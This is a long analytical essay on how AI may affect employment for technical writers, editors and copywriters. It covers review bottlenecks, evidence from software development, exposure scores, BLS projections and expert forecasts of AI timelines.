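The first row is the closest to a technical writer's work, but its q applies only to writing of that kind, not to her whole job. If she spends half her time on such writing and AI saves no time on the other half, it saves 31% of her hours, so q is 0.69. That is close to the first worked example, so a 16% fall or a 20% rise in jobs reasonably illustrates what current tools could do where employers use them well.

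### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that AI does not do and that limits how much work can be finished. Checking is the obvious example in documentation. Take GDPval's averages of 109 minutes to review a piece of AI work and 404 to do the task by hand, and suppose a writer checks every draft and redoes the bad ones from scratch. If p is the share of drafts that she accepts, the human time per finished document is:

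minutes = 109 + (1 − p) × 404

With p at 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro's win-or-tie rate on GDPval, this comes to 214 minutes, so q is 0.53. If half of the drafts that lost to a professional's work are good enough to publish, q is 0.40. If the writer could accept fewer than 27% of the drafts, she would be quicker without AI. If every draft were perfect but she still checked them all, q would still be 0.27.

The same calculation gives the cost of a completed task, which matters more to an employer than the price of a single model run. At $50 an hour, the work costs $337 without AI and $178 with it. Computing would have to cost nearly $160 per attempt to cancel the saving, so checking most documents probably costs far more than running the AI.

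Access to engineers is another bottleneck, and faster drafting does not remove the obstacles to reviewing documentation. These include badly planned schedules, competing priorities, and gaps in expertise between writers and reviewers, according to *A Second Set of Eyes* (2026), which is based on interviews with 31 experienced technical writers.

Whether a bottleneck protects writers' jobs depends on whose time is scarce. Consider again the department that produces 400 documents a year at 20 hours each, and assume its engineers have time to review at most 440. AI cuts the writing time to 14 hours per document. At an elasticity of 1.5, the company would want 683 documents, enough work for six writers. But it can only get 440, which take 6,160 hours, or less than four writers' work. The shortage of engineers' time turns a 20% gain in writing jobs into a 23% loss. If the writers' own time had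 been scarce, for example because only they could test the instructions, the company would have had a reason to keep them.

Legal responsibility can also keep people involved. Richmond gives the example of court reporters. Their work is highly exposed to AI, but most American jurisdictions still require a person to certify each transcript. Technical writers generally have no such protection. A manufacturer will want somebody to answer for a safety instruction, but that person can be an engineer or a lawyer instead of a technical writer.

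Some economists are more optimistic about jobs that AI can only partly do. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a job whose output is worthless unless every task goes well. In their model, when AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest, does them better, and may earn more.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models the value of a worker's output as the product of the quality of all her tasks, where the quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it. Suppose a writer divides her time equally between finding facts, drafting, formatting and checking, with a quality of 1 for each. Her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over drafting and formatting at quality θ, she can spend twice as long on the other two tasks, and the output becomes 2 × 2 × θ². This is more than 1 whenever θ is above 0.5, so AI just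 over half as good as she is at drafting and formatting would still improve the result.

The model probably overstates how much documentation benefits from writers' extra time. Once a writer has confirmed that a password link expires after ten minutes, spending longer on that statement won't make it more accurate. The extra time is valuable where she used to skip checks or had no chance to test the product, but it adds almost nothing where the page was already correct. Even when the page does improve, the company will keep the same number of writers only if it wants more or better documentation.

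Imas argues that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk than jobs with many, because an employer that automates the last remaining task saves the whole salary. By this reasoning, a content writer who turns briefs into articles is more vulnerable than a technical writer with nine different duties. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) add that the gains from AI depend on whether the steps that suit it are next to each other. Drafting, formatting and publishing usually are, so one person can check the result once at the end instead of after each step.

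Replacement could also come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that employers may automate several tasks at once even if AI has been improving smoothly. A reader of Imas's article inferred that office workers might become more and more valuable until their last task is automated. In that case, rising pay, like rising employment, would be poor evidence that a writing job will last.

### What happened in software

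Software is the closest field to writing in which researchers have followed AI's gains from single tasks to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

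| Output per developer | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer told MIT Sloan in September 2026 that developers say they can do in minutes what used to take a day. The table suggests they can be right and still release only 30% more software.

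A jobs forecast depends heavily on which row is used. If developers' hours stayed the same, 2.8 times as many commits means a q of 0.36, while 1.3 times as many releases means a q of 0.77. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives a 40% fall in jobs for the first and a 12% fall for the second. For the same reason, someone estimating the effect on technical writers should count correct, published pages rather than drafts.

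Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still have to do to review and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage (ρ = −3 in the notation used earlier for computing power). If the two inputs start with equal weight, even unlimited code could raise that stage's output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

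Limited demand may be a further bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not. Publishing shows a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Writers can self-publish without anyone's approval, so nothing held back the supply, but readers had no more time to read.

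Companies can get around a review bottleneck by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company reached that target in ten months. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they adopted AI, then kept growing with experience.

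Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company had to undo changes or fix them later no more often than before. Either the old reviews had caught little that mattered, or the automated ones were a fair replacement, or the damage takes longer to appear. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence from elsewhere that people reviewing AI-generated code go through 11.8% more rounds of review than for human-written code.

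This is a serious objection to treating the 0.27 floor as permanent. If a documentation department stopped checking routine pages, q could fall much further, and the temptation to do so will grow as AI drafts improve. The department would also be taking a bigger risk than the software company did. Faulty code often fails a test or crashes, but if a help page gives the wrong deadline for cancelling a payment, customers may follow it for months before anyone complains.

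He and his colleagues treat their company's gains as an upper bound because they consider it an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools. The gains were concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code. Writers who maintain twenty-year-old manuals might also gain little.

### From capability to use

Employers need time to adopt what AI can already do. Richmond finds that in the jobs he considers most at risk of automation, language models could help with tasks that take up 90% of working time, but the observed use of ChatGPT at work covers only 24%.

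The gap is real but hard to interpret. The data cover consumer ChatGPT accounts in the second half of 2025, so they leave out companies' own systems and other firms' models. Richmond's calculation also compares each task's share of ChatGPT use with its share of working time, so the 24% would have been the same if everyone had used ChatGPT twice as much for the same mix of tasks. In surveys that ask businesses whether they use AI, such as the Census Bureau's, a company where one salesperson uses a chatbot for emails gives the same answer as one that uses AI to write its whole help site.

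The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects to take decades, because organisations change much more slowly than technology does. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them. Researchers have made a similar point about computers, which raised productivity between the 1970s and the 1990s only where companies also reorganised work and taught new skills.

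The counterargument is that AI for writing needs very little of this, because it produces the same kind of file that a writer does and anyone with a web browser can use it. Code is also text, and at He and colleagues' company the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year. Some employers also pressure staff to adopt AI quickly. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

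Convenience alone doesn't get most workers to use AI regularly, though. Copilot was a button in a program that the workers already had open, but only about 40% of those with access used it regularly during the six-month trial. A better version than that early one would presumably attract more people. But technical writers also have to give the AI confidential product information, and those interviewed for *A Second Set of Eyes* named security risks and unreliable output among their problems with language models.

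AI adoption is therefore likely to be slower in documentation departments than in commercial copywriting. A manufacturer that wants AI to maintain its manuals has to connect it to engineering records, decide who checks the pages, and persuade the engineers to cooperate. The software company took ten months to double its output under nearly ideal conditions, so an ordinary manufacturer seems more likely to need a few years than a few months, though decades would be surprising. A shop that buys product descriptions from a self-employed copywriter has nothing to reorganise, so it can try a chatbot and stop ordering from her within a week.

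## Exposure scores and official job projections

A technical writer who looks up what AI will do to her job will probably find a published table of either exposure scores or official job projections. Exposure scores rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The projections, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), estimate how many jobs each occupation will have in ten years.

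### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET's lists of the tasks in each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, using data from 2023), experts and GPT-4 each judged whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half. A task has direct exposure if the model alone could save that much time, and software-enabled exposure if the saving would need extra software, such as a program that lets the model search a company's files.

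BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the researchers then calculate three scores for each occupation. The narrow score counts only direct exposure. The broad score also counts software-enabled exposure, and the intermediate score gives it half weight.

The table covers five of the duties that BLS lists for technical writers and applies all three to each. The ratings are illustrative, and each duty has equal weight.

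| Duty | Rating | Narrow | Intermediate | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write or revise content | Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit other people's material | Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standardise content across platforms | Software-enabled | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Add graphs and illustrations | Software-enabled | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Study the product and talk with its designers | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure score** | | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

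The same ratings produce scores from 40% to 80%, depending only on how much weight each score gives to extra software, much of which didn't exist in 2023. Companies can now buy agents that search their files and edit pages across a website, so the broad score is probably the better guide to what AI could help with today.

Weighting the duties equally is also questionable. If the writer spends half her time studying the product and talking with its designers, and divides the rest equally among the other four duties, the scores fall to 25%, 37.5% and 50%. Researchers can't easily correct for this without data on the hours spent on each duty.

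Estimating a change in jobs from an exposure score also requires the elasticity of demand. Suppose the five duties take equal time and AI saves exactly half the time on each exposed one. The writer then saves 20% of her hours by the narrow count and 40% by the broad one. The employment formula from the previous section gives an 11% or 23% fall in jobs if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and a 12% or 29% rise if it is 1.5. An exposure score is also not the probability that an occupation will be automated, which Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013.

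Other exposure scores use different raters or rate something other than tasks. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang used the same approach as *GPTs are GPTs* but had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, rate the tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. Their data come from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023) rates 41 work activities common to all occupations and ranks occupations by how important the highly exposed activities are. It calls the top quarter "most exposed", so the size of that group doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

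In *US Job Market Visualizer*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a language model rate 342 whole occupations from 0 to 10 for exposure to AI. He instructed the model to give at least a 7 to any job that can be done entirely on a computer at home, and he listed copywriters as an example of an 8 or 9. A high score for copywriters therefore reflects his instructions and isn't independent evidence. Karpathy says the site is not a serious economic publication, but screenshots of its coloured map can easily circulate without that warning.

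### Scores based on actual use

Anthropic and Microsoft have scored occupations by what people use their chatbots for. Anthropic matches Claude conversations, and requests sent to Claude by other companies' software, to O*NET tasks. It counts only work-related use on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as ones AI could speed up, and it gives more weight to tasks that people tend to hand over to Claude than to those they work on with it. Microsoft matches Copilot conversations to broader work activities, and its score accounts for how often the AI succeeds and how much of the activity it covers.

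These scores show that people use AI for a kind of work, but not who those people are. If a shop owner asks Claude for a product description, Anthropic can match the request to a copywriter's task even though no copywriter was involved. The shop owner may be using Claude because she has stopped paying a copywriter. A high score could therefore mean that writers use AI a lot or that their clients do, and these two situations affect writers' incomes very differently.

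Programmers had the highest exposure on Anthropic's measure, at 75%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI*. Computer support specialists ranked tenth, at 47%. No writing occupation was in the top ten, so none scored above 47%.

Theoretical scores for writing are much higher. Singulariki, an unofficial website that compiles published scores, gives writers and authors a score that rounds to 100% on what appears to be the broad version of Eloundou and colleagues' measure. If that is right, AI could in principle halve the time needed for nearly every task in the occupation, while Anthropic estimates that actual use of Claude covers less than half of the work.

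Slow adoption probably explains part of this gap, but the measures also count different things. Claude is only one of several chatbots, and people who write for a living may prefer another. The investment firm Apollo (2026) argues that scores based on Claude's records probably understate how widely AI affects occupations. It also reports that studies disagree most about the occupations with the highest average exposure, which is a reason not to rely on any single score for a writing job.

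### The BLS exposure categories

In August 2026 BLS combined five of these measures into one classification of 831 occupations. Three are theoretical measures by Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two are Anthropic's and Microsoft's measures of observed use.

The five measures use different scales, so BLS first converts every score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score on the same measure. Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their measure, three based on human ratings and three on GPT-4's, and BLS takes the median of the six ranks. Some measures don't cover every occupation, so BLS filled 211 gaps, out of 4,155 combinations of occupation and measure, by predicting the missing rank from the other measures and the occupation's broader group.

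BLS then calculates two medians for each occupation, one across the three theoretical measures and one across the two based on use. A clustering algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

Singulariki's unofficial figures for writers and authors show how the medians work. The occupation ranks at the 73rd percentile on Felten and colleagues' measure and the 95th on Eloundou and colleagues'. The theoretical median is the middle of three ranks, so it would lie between 73 and 95 whatever the third rank was. The median for observed use is the midpoint of two ranks. Writers and authors are at the 100th percentile on Microsoft's measure, so if they were at the 80th on Anthropic's, the median would be 90. BLS's ranks may differ, partly because BLS uses all six versions of Eloundou and colleagues' measure.

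Infobae's *La IA no afecta por igual a todos los trabajos* (2026) lists journalists and translators in the "very high" exposure category, along with lawyers, engineers and architects. The low category has 213 occupations and the other three have 206 each, so about a quarter of all occupations are rated "very high".

The categories show only how exposed an occupation is relative to others. If AI became twice as useful for every task, the percentile ranks and categories would stay the same. The broad, gradual improvement that Mertens and colleagues found may therefore not show up in a ranking. An occupation could even move from "high" to "moderate" while AI took over more of its work, because other occupations' exposure had grown faster.

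The ratings are also old. BLS warns that its theoretical sources are based on AI no more capable than what was available in mid-2023. The longest time horizon METR has measured for any model available then is under four minutes. The age of the ratings probably matters little for drafting, which language models could already speed up considerably. It matters more for tasks such as finding a change in a company's code and correcting every documentation page it affects, because an agent can now attempt them. Most of the sources also leave out image and video generation, so they may understate AI's usefulness for illustrating a manual.

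Another limitation is that all five sources treat the tasks or abilities in a job as independent. The technical writer in the example above has a broad score of 80% whether she can easily reach the product's designers or has to wait two weeks for an answer. If she has to wait, AI might hardly increase the number of pages she finishes, because the wait is a bottleneck.

BLS says that an exposure category does not forecast employment, wages, productivity or AI adoption, and does not separate automation from augmentation. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers both have "very high" exposure, yet BLS projects that employment by 2035 will fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers. For lawyers, it projects growth of about 5%.

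### What BLS projects for writing jobs

BLS publishes new ten-year projections every year. The latest edition covers 2025 to 2035.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Jobs in 2035 | Change | What BLS says about demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | 46,400 | 46,700 | +1% | New products need documentation, but AI tools may slow growth |
| Editors | 105,000 | 103,800 | −1% | Print newspapers and magazines are losing ground |
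| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% | |

BLS projects 0% growth for media and communication workers as a whole, a group that also includes writers and authors. It projects that technical writers and editors together will lose fewer than 1,000 of their 151,400 jobs, or roughly half a percent. In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes instead of the exact numbers, but even the direction means little for changes this small. Overall, BLS expects writing jobs to stay roughly level while total employment grows.

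BLS's *Editors* doesn't mention AI in its explanation for the projected 1% decline, so it is a misreading to cite that figure as an official forecast of AI's effect on editing. Earlier editions projected moderate growth for writers and authors. BLS's *Writers and Authors* projected 4% growth from 2022 to 2032, and BLS's *Careers in Reading* projected 5% growth from 2023 to 2033, from 150,700 jobs to 158,400. The newer 0% figure covers the whole group that includes writers and authors, so it doesn't show how much their own outlook has changed.

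Although BLS projects level employment for technical writers, it expects about 3,200 openings a year, nearly all of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. The projection therefore depends on employers continuing to fill these vacancies. If they left half of them unfilled, employment would shrink by about 3.4% a year, or 29% over ten years, even without any layoffs.

Education seems to matter more than exposure in the projections overall. Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* reports that, among the most exposed occupations in the 2024–34 projections, those that usually require a bachelor's degree grow by 7.2%, while those that require some college or an associate's degree shrink by 4.2%. Technical writers and editors typically need a bachelor's degree, but BLS projects almost no growth for technical writers and a slight decline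 for editors.

Anthropic found that occupations with more exposure on its measure have slower projected growth, CBS News reports. But the measure and the BLS projections are not independent. BLS used Felten and colleagues' scores, and later Eloundou and colleagues', to choose which occupations to research for possible AI effects, and Anthropic's measure also relies on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Some of the agreement may therefore come from this shared source rather than from the labour market.

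### The assumption about technological progress

BLS first projects the labour force and overall economic growth, then output and employment in each industry, and finally employment in each occupation. At every stage it relies mainly on past relationships in the data, and it assumes that technology and productivity will advance at about their historical pace.

In the technical note to its projections, BLS states that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. BLS describes the projections as a scenario that follows from its assumptions, not as a forecast.

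Citing the projected 1% growth for technical writers as evidence that AI won't automate the job quickly is circular, because the projection assumes that progress will be no faster than usual, which is the point in dispute. The projection isn't evidence for fast automation either. It is a reasonable baseline for someone who expects AI to spread through offices as slowly as earlier technologies did, but that expectation has to be justified on other grounds.

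The projected total of 176.2 million jobs is even less informative about AI. BLS estimates how many people will want jobs in 2035 and assumes full employment, meaning that nearly all of them will have one, so the total would not reflect mass unemployment even if automation caused it.

Faster progress need not change the projections for individual occupations either. Suppose AI doubled every industry's output per hour. Under BLS's method, total output would also double and the number of technical writers would stay the same, as in the employment formula with an elasticity of 1. The projection would change only if AI raised productivity more in some industries than in others. BLS could include such differences, but says it has no data to estimate them and that guessing would be "highly speculative".

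BLS still considers AI in its projections. Its economists read the research, interview experts, and adjust individual occupations when they find convincing evidence. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists arts, design, entertainment, sports and media among the groups where most of the changes are concentrated. Technical writers, editors, and writers and authors all belong to that group. But *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains that the bureau generally adjusts its models only when research gives clear expectations about a technology's effect on employment.

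BLS can project a steep decline when it has convincing evidence. It expects employment of word processors and typists to fall by 34% by 2035, partly because of automation and partly because other workers now do their own typing. Technical writers could lose work in the same way if engineers used AI to write their own help pages. The 1% projection for technical writers suggests that BLS has not yet found convincing evidence of this, which is mildly reassuring about the next year or two but not about 2035.

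BLS is cautious mainly because new technology has tended to change occupations gradually. Jobs combine many tasks, and employers need time to work out how to use the technology. This argument is sound for manufacturers' manuals but weaker for commercial copywriting, where clients have little to reorganise. Most past technologies required new equipment or training, so a projection based on their average pace could easily underestimate how fast copywriting will change.

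Caution also makes the projections slow to reflect sudden changes. In the 2024–34 edition, BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects a loss of 153,700 customer service jobs over the decade. Yet Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* reports that employment in that occupation fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025 alone. The two figures come from different BLS programmes, and one bad year need not be the start of a trend or the result of AI. The next edition nevertheless projected another fall of about 5% over ten years. The projections for technical writers are similarly steady. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives growth of 1% from 56,400 jobs in 2024, and the newest edition again gives 1%, although its starting count is 10,000 lower.

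## Expert forecasts and their record

BLS assumes that technology will keep advancing at about its historical pace. People who forecast when AI will reach human level don't have to assume this. News reports often reduce their forecasts to a single year, which depends heavily on the wording of the survey question and the method used to combine the answers.

### How a survey produces a date

The research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept most of the questions the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part.

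For each milestone, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years. The other half receive the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities. The two versions produce different dates, although they should produce similar ones. Respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it weights them equally.

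The researchers then fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability for every year, and average the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. An invented example with three researchers shows how this works:

| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 | By 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
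| Researcher B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Researcher C | 2% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Average | 24% | 45% | 63% | 83% |

The average of the three researchers' forecast curves passes 50% in about 2049. The median of their individual 50% dates is 2045, and the mean is 2067 because one sceptic gave a much later date. All three years are defensible summaries of the same opinions. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

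The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" every month. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mainly about geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, whereas AI Impacts estimated that its 2023 survey took 16 minutes. The extra time should improve the forecasts, but the superforecasters' skill at predicting geopolitical events may not carry over to AI.

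LEAP's best-known date for AGI, 2050, is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives that condition an 80% chance of being met. If it is met, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Headlines tend to give the year without the condition. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, when a straight line between the published points gives a conditional probability of 62.5%.

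The question is also about what the panel will believe, and forecasts on such questions are easy to misreport. If forecasters expect 30% of a panel to say that a scenario has come true, they haven't given the scenario a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed this kind of error in its account of an earlier question.

### What has to happen by the date

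| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One AI system passes a set of tests ("weakly general AI") | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One AI system passes a harder set, including a physical assembly task | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
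| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts. Its two dates are forecasts of when AI systems will pass particular sets of tests, neither of which resembles the ordinary work of a documentation department.

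LEAP's definition of AGI is much closer to office work, and very demanding. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The 2050 forecast is therefore for when AI meets this standard in the last such occupation, and AI could meet it in technical writing decades earlier without affecting the forecast. The definition is lenient on cost, however, because the system may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. AGI could therefore exist by LEAP's standard while a technical writer was still much cheaper.

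Experts give earlier dates for AGI when it is defined more loosely. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of respondents said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. LEAP's median expert gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Because the poll's sample is small, who chose to answer may explain some of the difference, but "a wide range of tasks" is also easier to satisfy than "every occupation".

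Who responded also affects the results of AI Impacts' fourth survey, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers and about 10% replied, which left 1,580 after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as the heads of their companies certainly do, the survey's forecast dates are later than a representative sample would give. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, having been collected two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour time horizon.

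### Tasks or occupations

The oddest result in the AI Impacts surveys is the gap between the researchers' forecast dates for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people (2042) and for machines doing every occupation (2098). An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The researchers have given far later dates for occupations in all four surveys.

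| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and her colleagues can't explain the gap but suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expect to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does.

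Some respondents may also have misread the question and pictured hospitals and law firms actually replacing their staff, even though both versions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a specialist review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake when it describes the date for occupations as one that requires economic deployment. The survey's wording rules out that requirement.

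It is safer to read the gap as a sign that researchers don't have stable opinions about dates this distant than as a rough measure of how long they expect employers to lag behind the technology. The survey doesn't show whether respondents mixed adoption into their answers, and half a century seems far too long a lag for a shop that buys product descriptions. Researchers' forecasts for all occupations moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, while their dates for 32 individual tasks moved by one year on average. Forecasts about individual tasks are therefore a better test of what experts know.

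### The writing milestones

Three of those tasks involve writing. The table's 2016 dates come from AI Impacts' summary of that survey. Its 2023 entries rely on Grace and her colleagues' list of tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. The list covers mathematics, physics, machine-learning research and house wiring but none of the writing tasks, so respondents expected all three within ten years.

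| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text as well as a fluent bilingual who isn't a trained translator | 2024 | By 2033 | Probably |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | By 2033 | Almost certainly |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 2049 | By 2033 | Open |

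AI Impacts doesn't declare milestones met. It kept asking about all the original tasks whether or not its researchers thought AI could already do them, so the last column is a judgement.

The essay is the clearest case. AI matches or beats experienced professionals in most GDPval comparisons, and a school essay is easier than most GDPval tasks. Schools were dealing with ChatGPT essays in early 2023, so AI could probably do this two or three years before the forecast date. The plagiarism condition is awkward to apply because conventional detectors look for copied text, and a language model mostly produces new text. The 2016 wording doesn't cover software that tries to recognise AI writing, which is a different obstacle.

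The translation forecast uses a low standard because it compares AI with an amateur translator. Current models probably meet that standard for widely spoken languages, so the 2024 date looks about right. But employers of professional translators can learn little from this. Shortening the question to "translating languages" also makes the forecast sound far more threatening than it is.

It may never be clear whether AI has reached the milestone of writing a bestselling novel. AI Impacts calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to, so the milestone could be met without an AI novel appearing on the bestseller list. An AI novel on the list wouldn't prove much either if a famous name or a large advertising budget sold the book. The forecast date for the milestone still moved at least 16 years closer between 2016 and 2023.

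One milestone in the 2023 survey is closer to a technical writer's job than any of these. To meet it, AI must take a research question in machine learning, conduct a study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. Respondents expected this to take 19 years, or until about 2042. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel sooner than a publishable paper on its own research. Documentation jobs likewise include some writing that requires the writer to find things out first and some that does not.

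### Frey and Osborne's 89%

The most quoted forecast about writing jobs predates all these surveys. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations. The figure usually quoted for technical writers is 89%, compared with about 4% for writers and authors.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine O*NET ratings of job requirements, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity, and applied it to all 702 occupations. The 89% is therefore roughly the probability the model gave that technical writing belongs with the jobs labelled automatable. The model does not include dates, wages or demand. Frey and Osborne suggested that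 automation might take a decade or two, but this was a loose guess made outside the model.

Many readers nevertheless took such figures as forecasts of job losses. Technical writing has had nothing like an 89% loss. If it had, the 46,400 jobs that BLS counted in 2025 would be what remained of about 420,000, and the occupation was never anywhere near that size.

This disproves the misreading but doesn't refute Frey and Osborne. Their claim was about what computers could do, and their time range extends to 2033. A single probability is also hard to disprove, since a job with an 89% chance of becoming automatable still has an 11% chance of not becoming so. A proper test would check whether about nine in ten of all the occupations rated near 89% had become automatable, which requires somebody to decide what counts as automatable.

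The ranking has held up less well than the number. A model that treats originality as an obstacle to automation will rate authors as safe and technical writers as exposed. But language models are good at producing fluent, varied prose on request, so copywriters and content writers, who belong to the category rated at 4%, now look more vulnerable than technical writers.

### Forecasts of the 80% time horizon

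Numerical capability forecasts with short deadlines are easier to score. In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
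| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. AI progress had exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year within three weeks of the survey's opening, and was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts forecast slower growth than the existing data showed. They expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 255 days left in the year, which is 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. That is slower than METR's 196-day trend since 2019, the slowest of its three. The experts expected a much sharper slowdown before the horizon reached 8 hours. Their forecast of mid-2030 implies 2.4 doublings in 50 months, or one every 21 months.

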